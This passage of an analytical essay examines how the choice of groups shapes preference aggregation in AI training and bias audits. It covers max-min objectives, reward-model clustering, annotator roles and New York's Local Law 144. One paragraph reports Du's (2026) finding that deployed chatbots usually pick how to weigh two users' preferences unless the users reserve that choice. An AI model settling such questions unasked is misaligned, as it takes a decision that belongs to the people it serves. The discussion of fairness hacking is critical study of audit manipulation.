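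| Grouping | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 8 | 8 | 7 | x and y tie |
| Ann and Bea together | 8 | 7 | 6 | x |
| Bea and Cal together | 7 | 8 | 6 | y |

Bea gives every option equal points, so her joint ranking with Ann is the same as Ann's own. The second stage counts this ranking twice, as if Bea cared about x as much as Ann does. Whoever assigns Bea to a group therefore decides the winner, even though Bea has no preference.

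Mori's proof builds on the earlier result for votes by treating each complete ranking as an option that a person can vote for. Weak Pareto and neutrality together guarantee the unanimity that the earlier result requires, so a rule with all four properties must be a priority rule over rankings. But neutrality gives no option an advantage, so many of the combined rankings must contain ties, and these ties lead to a contradiction with weak Pareto.

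With two or three options, two rules remain possible. One builds the ranking from the top. Its first tier contains every option that anybody ranks first, its second tier contains every option that anybody ranks highest among those left, and so on. The other builds the ranking from the bottom up. In a choice between two options, both rules produce a tie if even one person disagrees with the rest, so a developer would hardly ever get an answer from them.

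Once there are four options, grouping can change the top-down rule's result, because a group's ranking can omit a member's preference that matters later. Suppose one person ranks the options w, x, z, y, another ranks them w, y, x, z, and a third ranks them x, w, y, z. Without groups, w and x tie for first and y and z tie for second. If the first two people form a group, their joint ranking puts w first, x and y tied for second, and z last. This ranking omits the first person's preference for z over y, so y ranks above z in the grouped result.

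Preferences over lotteries contain some information about intensity. If someone is indifferent between z and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance each of x and y, then z lies halfway between x and y for them. Economists represent such preferences with utility numbers whose zero and unit are arbitrary for each person. Mori proves that the same four properties are incompatible for these preferences too, even with only three options. If weak Pareto is strengthened so that one person's preference decides whenever nobody else objects, representative consistency fails even if anonymity and neutrality are not required.

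Mori also tests a natural candidate, relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Suppose Ann gives x, z and y the values 1, 0.5 and 0, Cal gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, and Bea is again indifferent. The three options tie. If Ann and Bea are grouped, their combined preference has the same order and proportions as Ann's. The rule rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and counts it twice, once for each member, so x wins. The rescaling causes this error. If the group instead reports its average utilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0, counting them twice and adding Cal's values gives the same three-way tie as without grouping.

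### Where the common scale comes from

Avoiding the impossibility requires a scale on which a group can report caring only half as much as Ann does. What must be comparable between people depends on the exponent. At $p = 1$, a point must mean the same for everyone, but each person can have a different zero, since adding ten points to Ann's reward for every policy raises all policies' scores equally. At $p = 0$, each person needs a meaningful zero, such as their reward from the current model, but people's units can differ, since doubling Ann's rewards multiplies every policy's Nash welfare by the same factor. Other exponents generally require both common units and meaningful zeros.

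Pairwise choices alone do not show how much someone cares about each choice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a version of this for a single set of preferences. When two policies differ on only two prompts and each gives the better answer on one, someone who cares more about the first prompt prefers a different policy from someone who cares more about the second, even though both make the same choices between answers. No training method that uses only these choices can pick the better policy in both cases. The argument also applies to two people who disagree, since their choices don't show which of them has more to gain or lose.

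The Bradley–Terry model turns frequencies of choice into distances between rewards, but this does not by itself make rewards comparable across people, because the unit depends on how inconsistent each person's choices are. If Ann picks one answer over another 73 per cent of the time, the model makes its reward one point higher for her. If Cal chooses at the same rates but is twice as careless, his preferences are twice as strong, yet the model assigns him the same rewards as Ann. Comparing their points requires assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, and I know of no reason why fatigue, reading speed and interest in the task should be equal across people.

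Regrouping people does not change the size-weighted average of group rewards when each person has a fixed reward, but it can when the rewards come from a separate model of each group's choices. Suppose 47 of 100 people prefer answer x and 53 prefer answer y. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices gives x a reward 0.12 points lower than y. Now suppose the developer fits separate models to a group of 20, of whom 19 prefer x, and to the other 80, of whom 28 prefer x. Answer x leads by 2.94 points in the small group and trails by 0.62 in the large one. The size-weighted average now puts x ahead by 0.09 because the model converts the small group's near-unanimity into a very large lead.

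Averaging the groups' percentages instead of their rewards removes this effect, since 95 per cent of 20 people and 35 per cent of 80 people make 47 per cent of 100. The same approach works with more answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer's Borda score as the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. It shows that a single Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data and no restriction on its rewards ranks answers by Borda score. If each group reports its Borda scores rather than a ranking, the size-weighted average is the same however people are divided into groups.

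This doesn't contradict Mori, because a list of scores contains more than a ranking. But it relies on the convention that beating one more alternative is worth the same to everybody. Rescaling each person's utilities once to run from 0 to 1 relies on a different convention, that everyone has equally much at stake between their best and worst options. Both conventions can be defended on the same grounds as one person, one vote, because they give people equal influence without measuring how much they care. Both also make the result depend on which answers are being compared, so whoever selects the answers gains some of the influence that the person drawing the groups has lost.

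However, someone who doubts that people's rewards can be compared has no reason to prefer the two-step objective. Averaging rewards within a group already assumes that a one-point gain for one member can offset a one-point loss for another, and combining groups assumes the same across groups. Partition invariance only requires the developer to apply one scale consistently.

### Reducing the effect of the boundaries

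Where people only cast votes and a group can report only whole seats or winners, the result will still depend somewhat on the group boundaries. Elections offer evidence on how much a better voting rule can reduce this dependence. Garg, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) simulated elections to the US House of Representatives in *Combatting Gerrymandering with Ranked Choice Voting*, with each district electing one or more members. They estimated local party support from presidential, Senate and governors' elections since 2008. For every state with at least two seats, an algorithm then searched for the map that most favoured Republicans, the one that most favoured Democrats, and the one whose seats best matched the votes. Districts had to be contiguous and nearly equal in population per seat. The search covered between a thousand and a trillion maps, depending on the state and the number of districts.

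The researchers compared winner-take-all voting with proportional rules, including the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates and surplus votes pass to their next choices. Their main results for proportional rules are:

| Seats per district | Effect on the most extreme maps |
|---|---|
| 2 | About half of the possible reduction, compared with single seats, in the gap between seats and votes |
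| 3 | A further reduction, with the Democrats' maximum falling from about 60 to about 57 per cent of seats nationally |
| 5 | Republicans win between 45 and 50 per cent, whichever party draws every map |

In a district with one seat, 51 per cent of the vote wins the seat. With two seats and a proportional rule, a party wins at least one seat if it has more than a third of the vote, and needs about two thirds to win both. Small shifts in the boundary therefore change fewer seats. Unlike single-seat districts, two-seat districts also made it possible to draw maps that were proportional, up to rounding, in practically every state.

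These simulations assume that voters rank all of their own party's candidates above the other party's. The conclusions held when Garg and colleagues simulated voters who cross party lines. But the simulations cover only two parties and districts on a map. A developer who sorts chatbot users into groups does not have to keep the groups contiguous and may not need to make them equal in size, so the room for manipulation could well be larger than in the House.

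The more seats a group has, the more precisely it can report its internal disagreement. A developer who collects votes on policies could let each group divide its weight in proportion to its members' votes, instead of giving all of it to the majority's favourite. In the example with nine voters, A would then receive two votes from each of two groups and none from the last, which adds up to its true total of four. Exact proportions remove the effect of group boundaries, and rounded proportions reduce it compared with winner-take-all.

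Adding seats to each district doesn't limit gerrymandering under every rule. Winner-take-all voting allowed severe gerrymandering at nearly all district sizes, since a bare majority could take several seats at once. Under proportional rules, the algorithm found more extreme maps with a mix of one-seat and two-seat districts than with one-seat districts alone, because a party could win the one-seat districts narrowly and still take a seat in each two-seat district with just over a third of the vote. A developer would create the same opportunity by letting large groups divide their weight but making small groups cast theirs as a block.

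## Developers: named categories and fitted clusters

In published training methods, developers decide how people are grouped. Some label every comparison with a named category, such as a country. Others let an algorithm group people by the choices they made, but control its settings. Two methods from 2024 show where the groups enter the training process in each case.

### Named groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from a dataset in which every comparison already carries one of $K$ group labels. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model itself until it favours the preferred answer in each pair. The loss measures how badly the model ranks the pairs. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, whereas Ramesh and colleagues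 minimise the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\pi)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss over group $g$'s comparisons, so this is max-min with losses in place of rewards. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group. At each step it draws a comparison, raises the weight of that comparison's group (by more if the loss is high), rescales the weights to sum to one, and adjusts the model by an amount proportional to the group's weight. A group whose loss stays high therefore gains influence. The algorithm also corrects for group size, so that a group with little data isn't at a disadvantage, but it never revises the group labels.

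Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of the method on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data ranged from 309 items for China to 712 for Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the variant reduced the highest loss for any country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave extra weight to the two countries on which the model had been least accurate from the start.

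The researchers aggregated each country's answers by plurality vote before applying the worst-case rule, max-min. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. On a question with two answers, a 51 to 49 split therefore trains the model in the same way as a unanimous vote. This removes minorities within a country before max-min can protect them.

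The label also affects what the model can learn, because the researchers add it to the prompt. Suppose two groups of equal size disagree about every pair of answers. With separate labels, the model can learn both sets of preferences, and both losses can approach zero. If the developer merges the groups under one label, the model can do no better than give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, which means a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per comparison under standard DPO. The merged group would probably have the highest loss, so training would keep putting weight on it without being able to reduce that loss. Merging never lowers the score of a policy whose rewards stay fixed, but here it removes information that the model needs.

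Ramesh and colleagues concede that their method has no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. A developer who defines groups like that would get something close to ordinary preference training, even though the objective is still meant to protect the worst-off group.

A successor, *APPA*, mainly changes the weights, basing them on a running average of each group's rewards and never letting a weight fall to zero. This improved the worst group's alignment by up to 28 per cent over plain averaging. The researchers still supply the groups, which are countries or demographic categories, but each group keeps its own comparisons and sends only its rewards to the server that trains the model. A developer using this setup couldn't sort individuals by their rewards, which is the most efficient way to search for a favourable partition,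 but could still merge whole groups or choose which ones to invite.

### Fitted clusters

Chakraborty and colleagues designed their max-min method for cases where nobody knows the groups. It needs a dataset that records who made each choice, and it finds the groups with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps:

1. The algorithm takes each person in turn and calculates how probable all of that person's choices are under each group's current reward model. It puts the person in the group with the highest probability.
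2. It refits each group's reward model to the choices of the people now in that group.

The algorithm repeats these steps until it meets a stopping criterion. Suppose one person has made three choices. The first reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.18, so the person joins the first group. The first product is less than twice the second, but the person now counts entirely as a member of the first group. Once the groups are stable, training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

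The developer has to set the number of groups at the start. Chakraborty and colleagues set it to two in their clustering test, which mixed two sets of users with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated all 60 users. After four rounds, the algorithm had put every user in the right group. This shows that it can recover two groups when there are two, but developers don't know in advance how many groups real people form.

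The number can decide which policy wins. Suppose a population contains three camps:

| Camp | Share of people | Reward from P | Reward from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 8 | 5 |
| Second | 20% | 7 | 5 |
| Third | 10% | 2 | 5 |

With three groups, max-min picks Q, because P leaves the third camp at 2. If the developer asks for two groups and the algorithm joins the second and third camps, their average under P is about 5.3, and max-min picks P, even though the developer has moved nobody by hand. The groups also depend on the initial reward models, since algorithms of this kind can settle on different groups from different starting points. The choice of prompts affects them too, because people who disagree about politics will look alike if they only compare recipes.

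Still, fitted clusters usually hide fewer differences among their members than named categories do, because each cluster groups people who made similar choices. Its average therefore describes most of them fairly well. But clusters have no names, so people can't tell which one they belong to and can hardly object to its boundaries.

The film-review experiment, in which a single reward model failed to reflect the minority's wish for concision, used artificial preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues built a dataset in which 80 per cent of the preferences favoured positive sentiment, as judged by an automatic classifier, and 20 per cent favoured shorter text. Max-min training made GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write reviews that were both positive and concise. The majority cared little about length and the minority was indifferent to sentiment, so one policy could satisfy both with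 almost no loss to either. The experiment shows that max-min can satisfy a preference that is lost in pooling, but it doesn't test cases where one group can gain only if another loses.

The test with simulated users shows more clearly how pooling affects a minority. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent when the first group was twice as large as the second, and to 42 per cent, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large.

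### How much the choice of groups matters

Redrawing named groups can change the winner only if people's rewards differ along the group boundaries. Ali, Zhao and colleagues measured some of these differences in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). Each of their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

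Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. Of these two ratings, gender predicted only toxicity, while ethnicity and political orientation predicted only emotional awareness. A developer who wanted to find no significant difference between groups on toxicity could therefore group people by ethnicity.

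Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on the ratings of opposing groups, with equal amounts of data for each, and repeated this with seven base models. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results. They also varied the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement between people who had rated the same answer:

| Choice in training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
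| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Five-point instead of two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Average rating instead of majority vote | Toxicity | −0.071 |
| All ratings kept instead of majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

For toxicity, replacing the majority vote with an average had about twice the effect of replacing male raters with female ones. The way a developer combines conflicting ratings can therefore matter more than the choice of raters. Agreement on toxicity within each of the six groups was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

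Ali and colleagues didn't combine the groups into one objective, so their results don't directly measure the effect of a new partition. But training on women alone instead of men alone shifts the weight between those two groups as far as possible, so 0.035 is probably close to the largest change in toxicity that a developer could expect from reweighting men and women with these data. Finer groups, or groups that follow opinions more closely, could differ by much more.

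Whether a developer recognises a group can also affect how much the developer learns about the group's members. In their October 2026 paper, Ding and colleagues consider a developer who lets an AI model guess most people's preferences and pays for human labels on only a fraction of the comparisons. Each group must reach a minimum average label quality. They prove that if the budget can meet all the minimums at once, there is a set of group weights under which maximising the weighted average leads to an allocation that meets them. They also construct a two-group case without such weights, in which one group could have had perfect labels but every allocation that maximises the overall average leaves its label quality arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem takes the groups and their minimums as given, so a developer who sets both has in effect chosen the weights.

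In their experiments with simulated users, Ding and colleagues picked a random tenth of the users as a priority group and obtained human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. Doubling this group's weight raised its label quality by 9 to 10 percentage points. The group then received more than a third of the human labels, and average label quality across all users fell, as did label quality for the worst-served users.

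Little of this difference remained after training. Ding and colleagues compared four settings of the priorities on two of their datasets and measured how well the trained models predicted the preferences of users seen in training. The results varied by at most 0.13 percentage points for the priority group, the worst-served tenth and all users together. But the priority group was a random tenth of users, so it had no distinctive tastes and the model could learn about it from everybody else's labels. A group with unusual preferences might gain or lose more.

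Countries and regions were the most common populations in Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey. The survey found 29 works that specified both what a model should do about disagreement and whose judgements it should match. Wu and Bodhwani counted a work more than once if it pursued several goals or used several kinds of population, which gave 38 entries: 17 for countries or regions, 14 for subgroups such as age bands, and 7 for a population as a whole. They warn that these figures describe their selection of papers, not the field. Convenience probably explains part of the pattern, since international surveys already come with country labels. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking, where feasible, whether conclusions hold under other plausible groupings.

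### Should developers draw the groups?

The answer depends partly on what developers want from annotators, the people who compare or rate answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- Extension: annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The designers can overrule them whenever they disagree.
- Evidence: annotators help the designers find something out. This can be a fact, such as whether a medication dosage is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive.
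- Authority: annotators settle the matter because they represent the public. The designers then have a reason to comply even if they think the annotators are wrong.

Coyne thinks that weighting annotators by group is unlikely to make sense when they only extend the developer's judgement, but may be appropriate in the other two roles. The role also affects who should draw the groups. Under extension, the developer wrongs nobody by grouping annotators as it likes, but it can't then claim that stakeholders made the decision. If annotators are evidence of what a population thinks, groups work like the strata in an opinion poll. Drawing them is a technical task, and outsiders can check the result against the population.

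Authority is the difficult case. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample. He also argues that combining authority with extension is inconsistent, because a designer who selects annotators for agreement or overrules them takes away their independence. A developer who redraws the groups after seeing which policy wins would also take away that independence. Coyne argues that although designers always set up the process, including how it combines judgements, they can still keep their distance once it is running, as a government does with an independent agency. A developer who keeps adjusting the groups cannot use this defence.

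Developers have a good claim to define the groups. They know how many comparisons each possible group would have and whether its reward is reliable enough to use. Anyone else would need access to the same data, which include individuals' choices. Coyne adds that companies have a reputational interest, and perhaps a free-speech interest, in how their models talk. Coyne sees no moral need to consult anyone else on matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. It is also clear who must answer for the product if the developer makes all the decisions, whereas a developer and an outside body with authority could blame each other.

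The data that help a developer draw reliable groups also show which groups favour which policy. A developer who fits rewards first and settles the groups afterwards can see the result of every option before choosing, and has money at stake in the choice. Suppose a chatbot has 900 free users and 100 paying ones. If each set of users forms one group and the groups are weighted equally, paying users have half the total weight. If the developer splits the paying users into four groups by industry, they have four fifths. Industry is a sensible category, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the developer chose it for that reason or for its effect on the weights.

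People can't hold a developer to account for a grouping they don't know about, which weakens the argument from accountability. Coyne warns of a related problem, in which a company advertises that independent annotators shaped its model but keeps most of the control itself, so that responsibility for any harm only appears to shift away from the company. A developer would be doing much the same if it chose the groups with the results in view and then announced that it had trained for the worst-off group.

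Coyne recommends splitting the annotation process by subject. Developers would decide on style, while a representative sample of the public would have binding input on whether a model should take positions in political controversies. It seems right to split the definition of groups by subject too. The results on toxicity and emotional awareness suggest that no single partition captures the important disagreements on every subject, and developers have a much better claim to draw the boundaries for tone of voice than for politics.

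### What is known about deployed models

The laboratory papers that Coyne examines describe simpler arrangements. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When they recruited annotators, they used 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the annotators by agreement. Coyne classifies OpenAI's approach as extension and Anthropic's as evidence.

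The two papers that Coyne considers clear examples of authority are research proposals. Coyne includes the method of Ramesh and colleagues because of its egalitarian justification. The other paper proposes jury learning, a 2022 method for building classifiers, for example to detect toxic comments. Whoever runs the classifier chooses which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions. In both methods, the annotators' supposed authority depends on groups that somebody else selected.

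The 2022 papers are also a poor guide to frontier models in late 2026, because AI models now make many of the comparisons. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model judges answers against written principles. The developer chooses these principles, or members of the public do in a variant called Collective Constitutional AI. The comparison stage may therefore have no human annotators to sort into groups.

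This evidence doesn't establish that any deployed frontier model combines group rewards. The experiments on group objectives used models with at most 14 billion parameters, often with simulated users. Neither those experiments nor Coyne documents a developer choosing groups to steer a model. The concern about developers therefore rests on the arithmetic of grouping and on what developers can see. The evidence can't show how often, if ever, they take advantage of this.

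Deployed models weigh people's preferences against each other in conversations, where outsiders can test them. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another was best for the less satisfied user. When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to weigh the two users, the models recommended an option in 93 to 98 per cent of cases. When the users reserved that decision for themselves, the models almost never recommended an option and instead asked the users how to combine their preferences.

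Under max-min, Du's two rules correspond to the two ways to group two people. If both users are in one group, the option with the highest total wins, and if each is in a separate group, the option that is best for the less satisfied user wins. So a model that picks between these options without asking makes the same choice as a developer who decides whether to put two people in one group.

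## Auditors and regulators: legal categories and selective reporting

Someone outside the company may also choose the groups a developer uses. Suppose an auditor publishes the lowest average reward among a set of groups, and customers avoid models with a low figure. The developer then has a reason to train the model to maximize that figure, which amounts to max-min with the auditor's partition. The auditor can therefore change the policy without access to the training run. In the four-person example, the developer would choose policy X if the auditor reported on the groups {a, b} and {c, d}, but policy Y if the auditor reported on {a, c} and {b, d}.

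That is an inference from incentives. The evidence on categories set by outsiders comes from fairness audits, which check whether a system treats groups of people differently, not from reward aggregation. Both use within-group averages, since a group's selection rate in a hiring audit is the average of 1 for each person selected and 0 for each person rejected. Both also create a temptation to choose groups after seeing the results. But an audit compares groups without combining them into one score, so it offers no evidence about the weights or exponents used in aggregation.

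### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* takes its groups from the EEO-1, a form employers use to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Auditors must compare two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations.

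For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The rule includes a worked example with about 2,570 applicants:

| Grouping | Highest selection rate | Lowest selection rate | Lowest impact ratio |
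|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men, 48.0% | Women, 47.0% | 0.98 |
| Race or ethnicity | White, 51.7% | Black, 43.6% | 0.84 |
| Both combined | White men, 52.2% | Native American women, 41.2% | 0.79 |

US federal agencies have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. In the example, only the finest grouping produces a ratio below that line. Merging groups can never lower the smallest impact ratio, because a merged group's selection rate lies between the rates of its parts, so the lowest rate can't fall and the highest can't rise. Merging never lowers a policy's score under size weights for much the same reason.

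Published audits show a similar pattern. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 of them from the law's first 16 months in *Auditing the Audits*. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. Some of the difference is probably noise, since the finer categories contain fewer people. Still, if employers could report only on sex, none of these audits would have shown a ratio below 0.8. The city prevents this by requiring employers to report all three groupings.

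The impact ratio is a poor training target by itself, because it depends only on the relative gap between groups' selection rates. A tool that selects 5 per cent of every group gets a perfect 1.00. A developer can also raise a low ratio by selecting fewer people from the favoured group, which would lower a power mean of the selection rates.

It is uncertain how strongly the audits influence what developers train for. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department explains that the law makes employers, not vendors, responsible for the audit and doesn't require any particular action in response to the results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination. A vendor's incentive to retrain its model therefore comes from customers, publicity and the risk of lawsuits. Some auditors encourage retraining. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating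 bias detection in AI hiring systems*, present their firm's auditing software as a way to turn a compliance cost into "product optimization". Several of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) also sold advice on reducing bias. These sources don't establish that vendors follow the advice or train specifically for the audited categories.

### Groups below 2 per cent of the data

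The city lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino use figures from the 2020 census to show which New Yorkers this could affect:

| Category | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more races | 1.83% | 1.57% | 3.40% |
| Some other race | 0.70% | 0.67% | 1.37% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.22% |
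| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

If an employer's applicants had the same demographics as the city, an auditor could drop Native Americans and Pacific Islanders from every comparison that involves race. The nearly 235,000 people of two or more races would appear in the comparison by race but could be dropped from the comparison by race and sex combined, because the men and the women would each fall below the threshold. People recorded as "some other race" would have to go into another category or count as unknown, because the city's tables don't include that label among their seven categories. Every other combination of sex and race makes up at least 7 per cent of the population.

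The statistical reason for the exclusion is that selection rates for small groups are unreliable. The ratio of 0.79 in the city's example is based on 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Even a tool that selects each applicant with a probability of one half will quite often select anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of 17 people. Without the exclusion, a single decision could make an employer look discriminatory.

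Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exclusion because it removes groups that are often the most vulnerable to bias, which they say defeats the purpose of the law. In the city's example, an auditor may drop the one group with a ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that ratios were frequently missing for Pacific Islanders and Native Americans in real audits. But the summary must still give the number of applicants in an excluded category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding them. A reader of the city's example can therefore recover the missing ratio by dividing the group's selection rate, 41.2, by the highest group's rate, 52.2.

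The threshold also serves its statistical purpose badly, because reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the data. In an audit of a million applications, an auditor may drop a group of 19,000, even though its selection rate would be accurate to within a percentage point. In the city's second worked example, which has only 168 applicants, the auditor must report on four Pacific Islander men and four Pacific Islander women because each group makes up 2.4 per cent of the data. Requiring a minimum group size, or a margin of error beside each ratio, would deal with the noise without excluding groups large enough to measure.

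Leaving out a small group can also change the other groups' ratios. Suppose 16 of 1,000 applicants belong to a small group and the rest belong to two large groups. A tool selects 12 of the 16, or 75 per cent, and selects 50 and 45 per cent of the large groups. Compared with the small group, the large groups have ratios of 0.67 and 0.60. If the auditor drops the small group, their ratios become 1.00 and 0.90. Auditors disagree about which groups can serve as the standard of comparison. In 54 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate.

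When a developer trains towards the audited figures, dropping a group from the audit changes whose outcomes count, which is a bigger change than redrawing the boundaries between groups. Under max-min, the developer could let the excluded group's selection rate fall to zero without lowering any reported ratio. If the auditor had merged the small group with a larger one, its members would still have had some influence on the combined group's average.

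### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

An outside body's categories affect training only if developers expect someone to check the results, and the law gave them little reason to expect that in its first years. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the department when they published their 2025 analysis. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged the enforcement system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

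The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy of enforcing existing laws. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Law firms therefore expect stricter enforcement of the hiring law, though they would also gain business from it.

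### Fairness hacking

Where no law fixes the groups, whoever tests a system can try many and report only some. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) call it intra-metric fairness hacking when a tester adds or removes attributes, such as age or race, until a system looks fair on a given measure. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the tester keeps the attribute and searches for a measure that gives the desired result. Both resemble p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result is statistically significant, except that a company that wants to look fair usually hopes for a result that isn't significant.

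Chance makes the search easy. A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent probability of finding a difference where none exists. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A critic who tests a perfectly fair system on 20 attributes will therefore find apparent discrimination 64 per cent of the time. The company can respond by reporting only the attributes that show no difference, and it can do the same when one of the differences is real. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then uses a level of 0.25 per cent, and the probability of a false alarm anywhere falls back to just under 5 per cent. (Tests of attributes such as race and income are rarely independent, so the 64 per cent is only a guide for real data.)

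Meding and Hagendorff first demonstrated the problem on simulated data, with 100 people and 1,000 attributes assigned at random. By construction, the algorithm had no bias against anybody, yet some of the attributes showed a gap between their two groups. The researchers then turned to a real health survey, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. They trained a simple model to predict how much medical care people use and checked it for bias on 134 attributes. The racial gaps on three measures were as follows, in percentage points:

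| Measure | Gap | 95% interval, race tested alone | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (how often the model makes a positive prediction) | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |
| Error rate (how often the model is wrong) | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Equal opportunity (how often it recognises true positives) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |

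A gap is statistically significant if its interval excludes zero. All three gaps are significant when race is the only attribute tested, but only the gap in statistical parity is still significant after the correction. So a company that wanted to play down the other two could test 133 more attributes, apply the standard correction, and report that it found no significant difference, even though the gaps would be as large as before. To prevent this, the list of attributes has to be settled before anyone sees the results, as Meding and Hagendorff recommend. They also want testers to report the size of each gap with its uncertainty. This would expose the tactic, since a 12-point gap with a very wide interval is hardly evidence of equal treatment.

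The choice of measure gave a tester even more freedom. The same model appeared biased against Black people on eight of 12 measures and against White people on the other four. Two measures indicated bias against widowed people, while the other ten indicated bias against everyone else. But Meding and Hagendorff found less room for intra-metric hacking in a more balanced version of a well-known census dataset, so a tester's freedom also depends on the data.

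The same methods would work on group rewards. An auditor who wanted to defend a policy could merge groups until the gaps in average reward shrank, or split them until each had too few people for any gap to be statistically significant.

Local Law 144 rules out much of this by prescribing the attributes and the measure. But it leaves auditors considerable freedom over the data. They may pool applications from several employers or use only those from certain periods, as long as the summary explains the choice. One auditor told the interviewers for *Auditing Work* that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of a client's dataset that would give "stellar results". Some audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection used test data instead of real applications, including scores from a random number generator.

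Missing data can affect an audit's results as much as the choice of data. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the ratios, as the rule prescribes. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case where all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. If those applicants were instead distributed like the known ones, the share was 28 per cent.

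### Regulators compared with auditors

A regulator has the better claim to decide which groups count, because it gets its authority from elected officials and can apply the same categories to every company. The public can also take part. For example, the city held two hearings on its draft rules and published the changes it made in response to comments.

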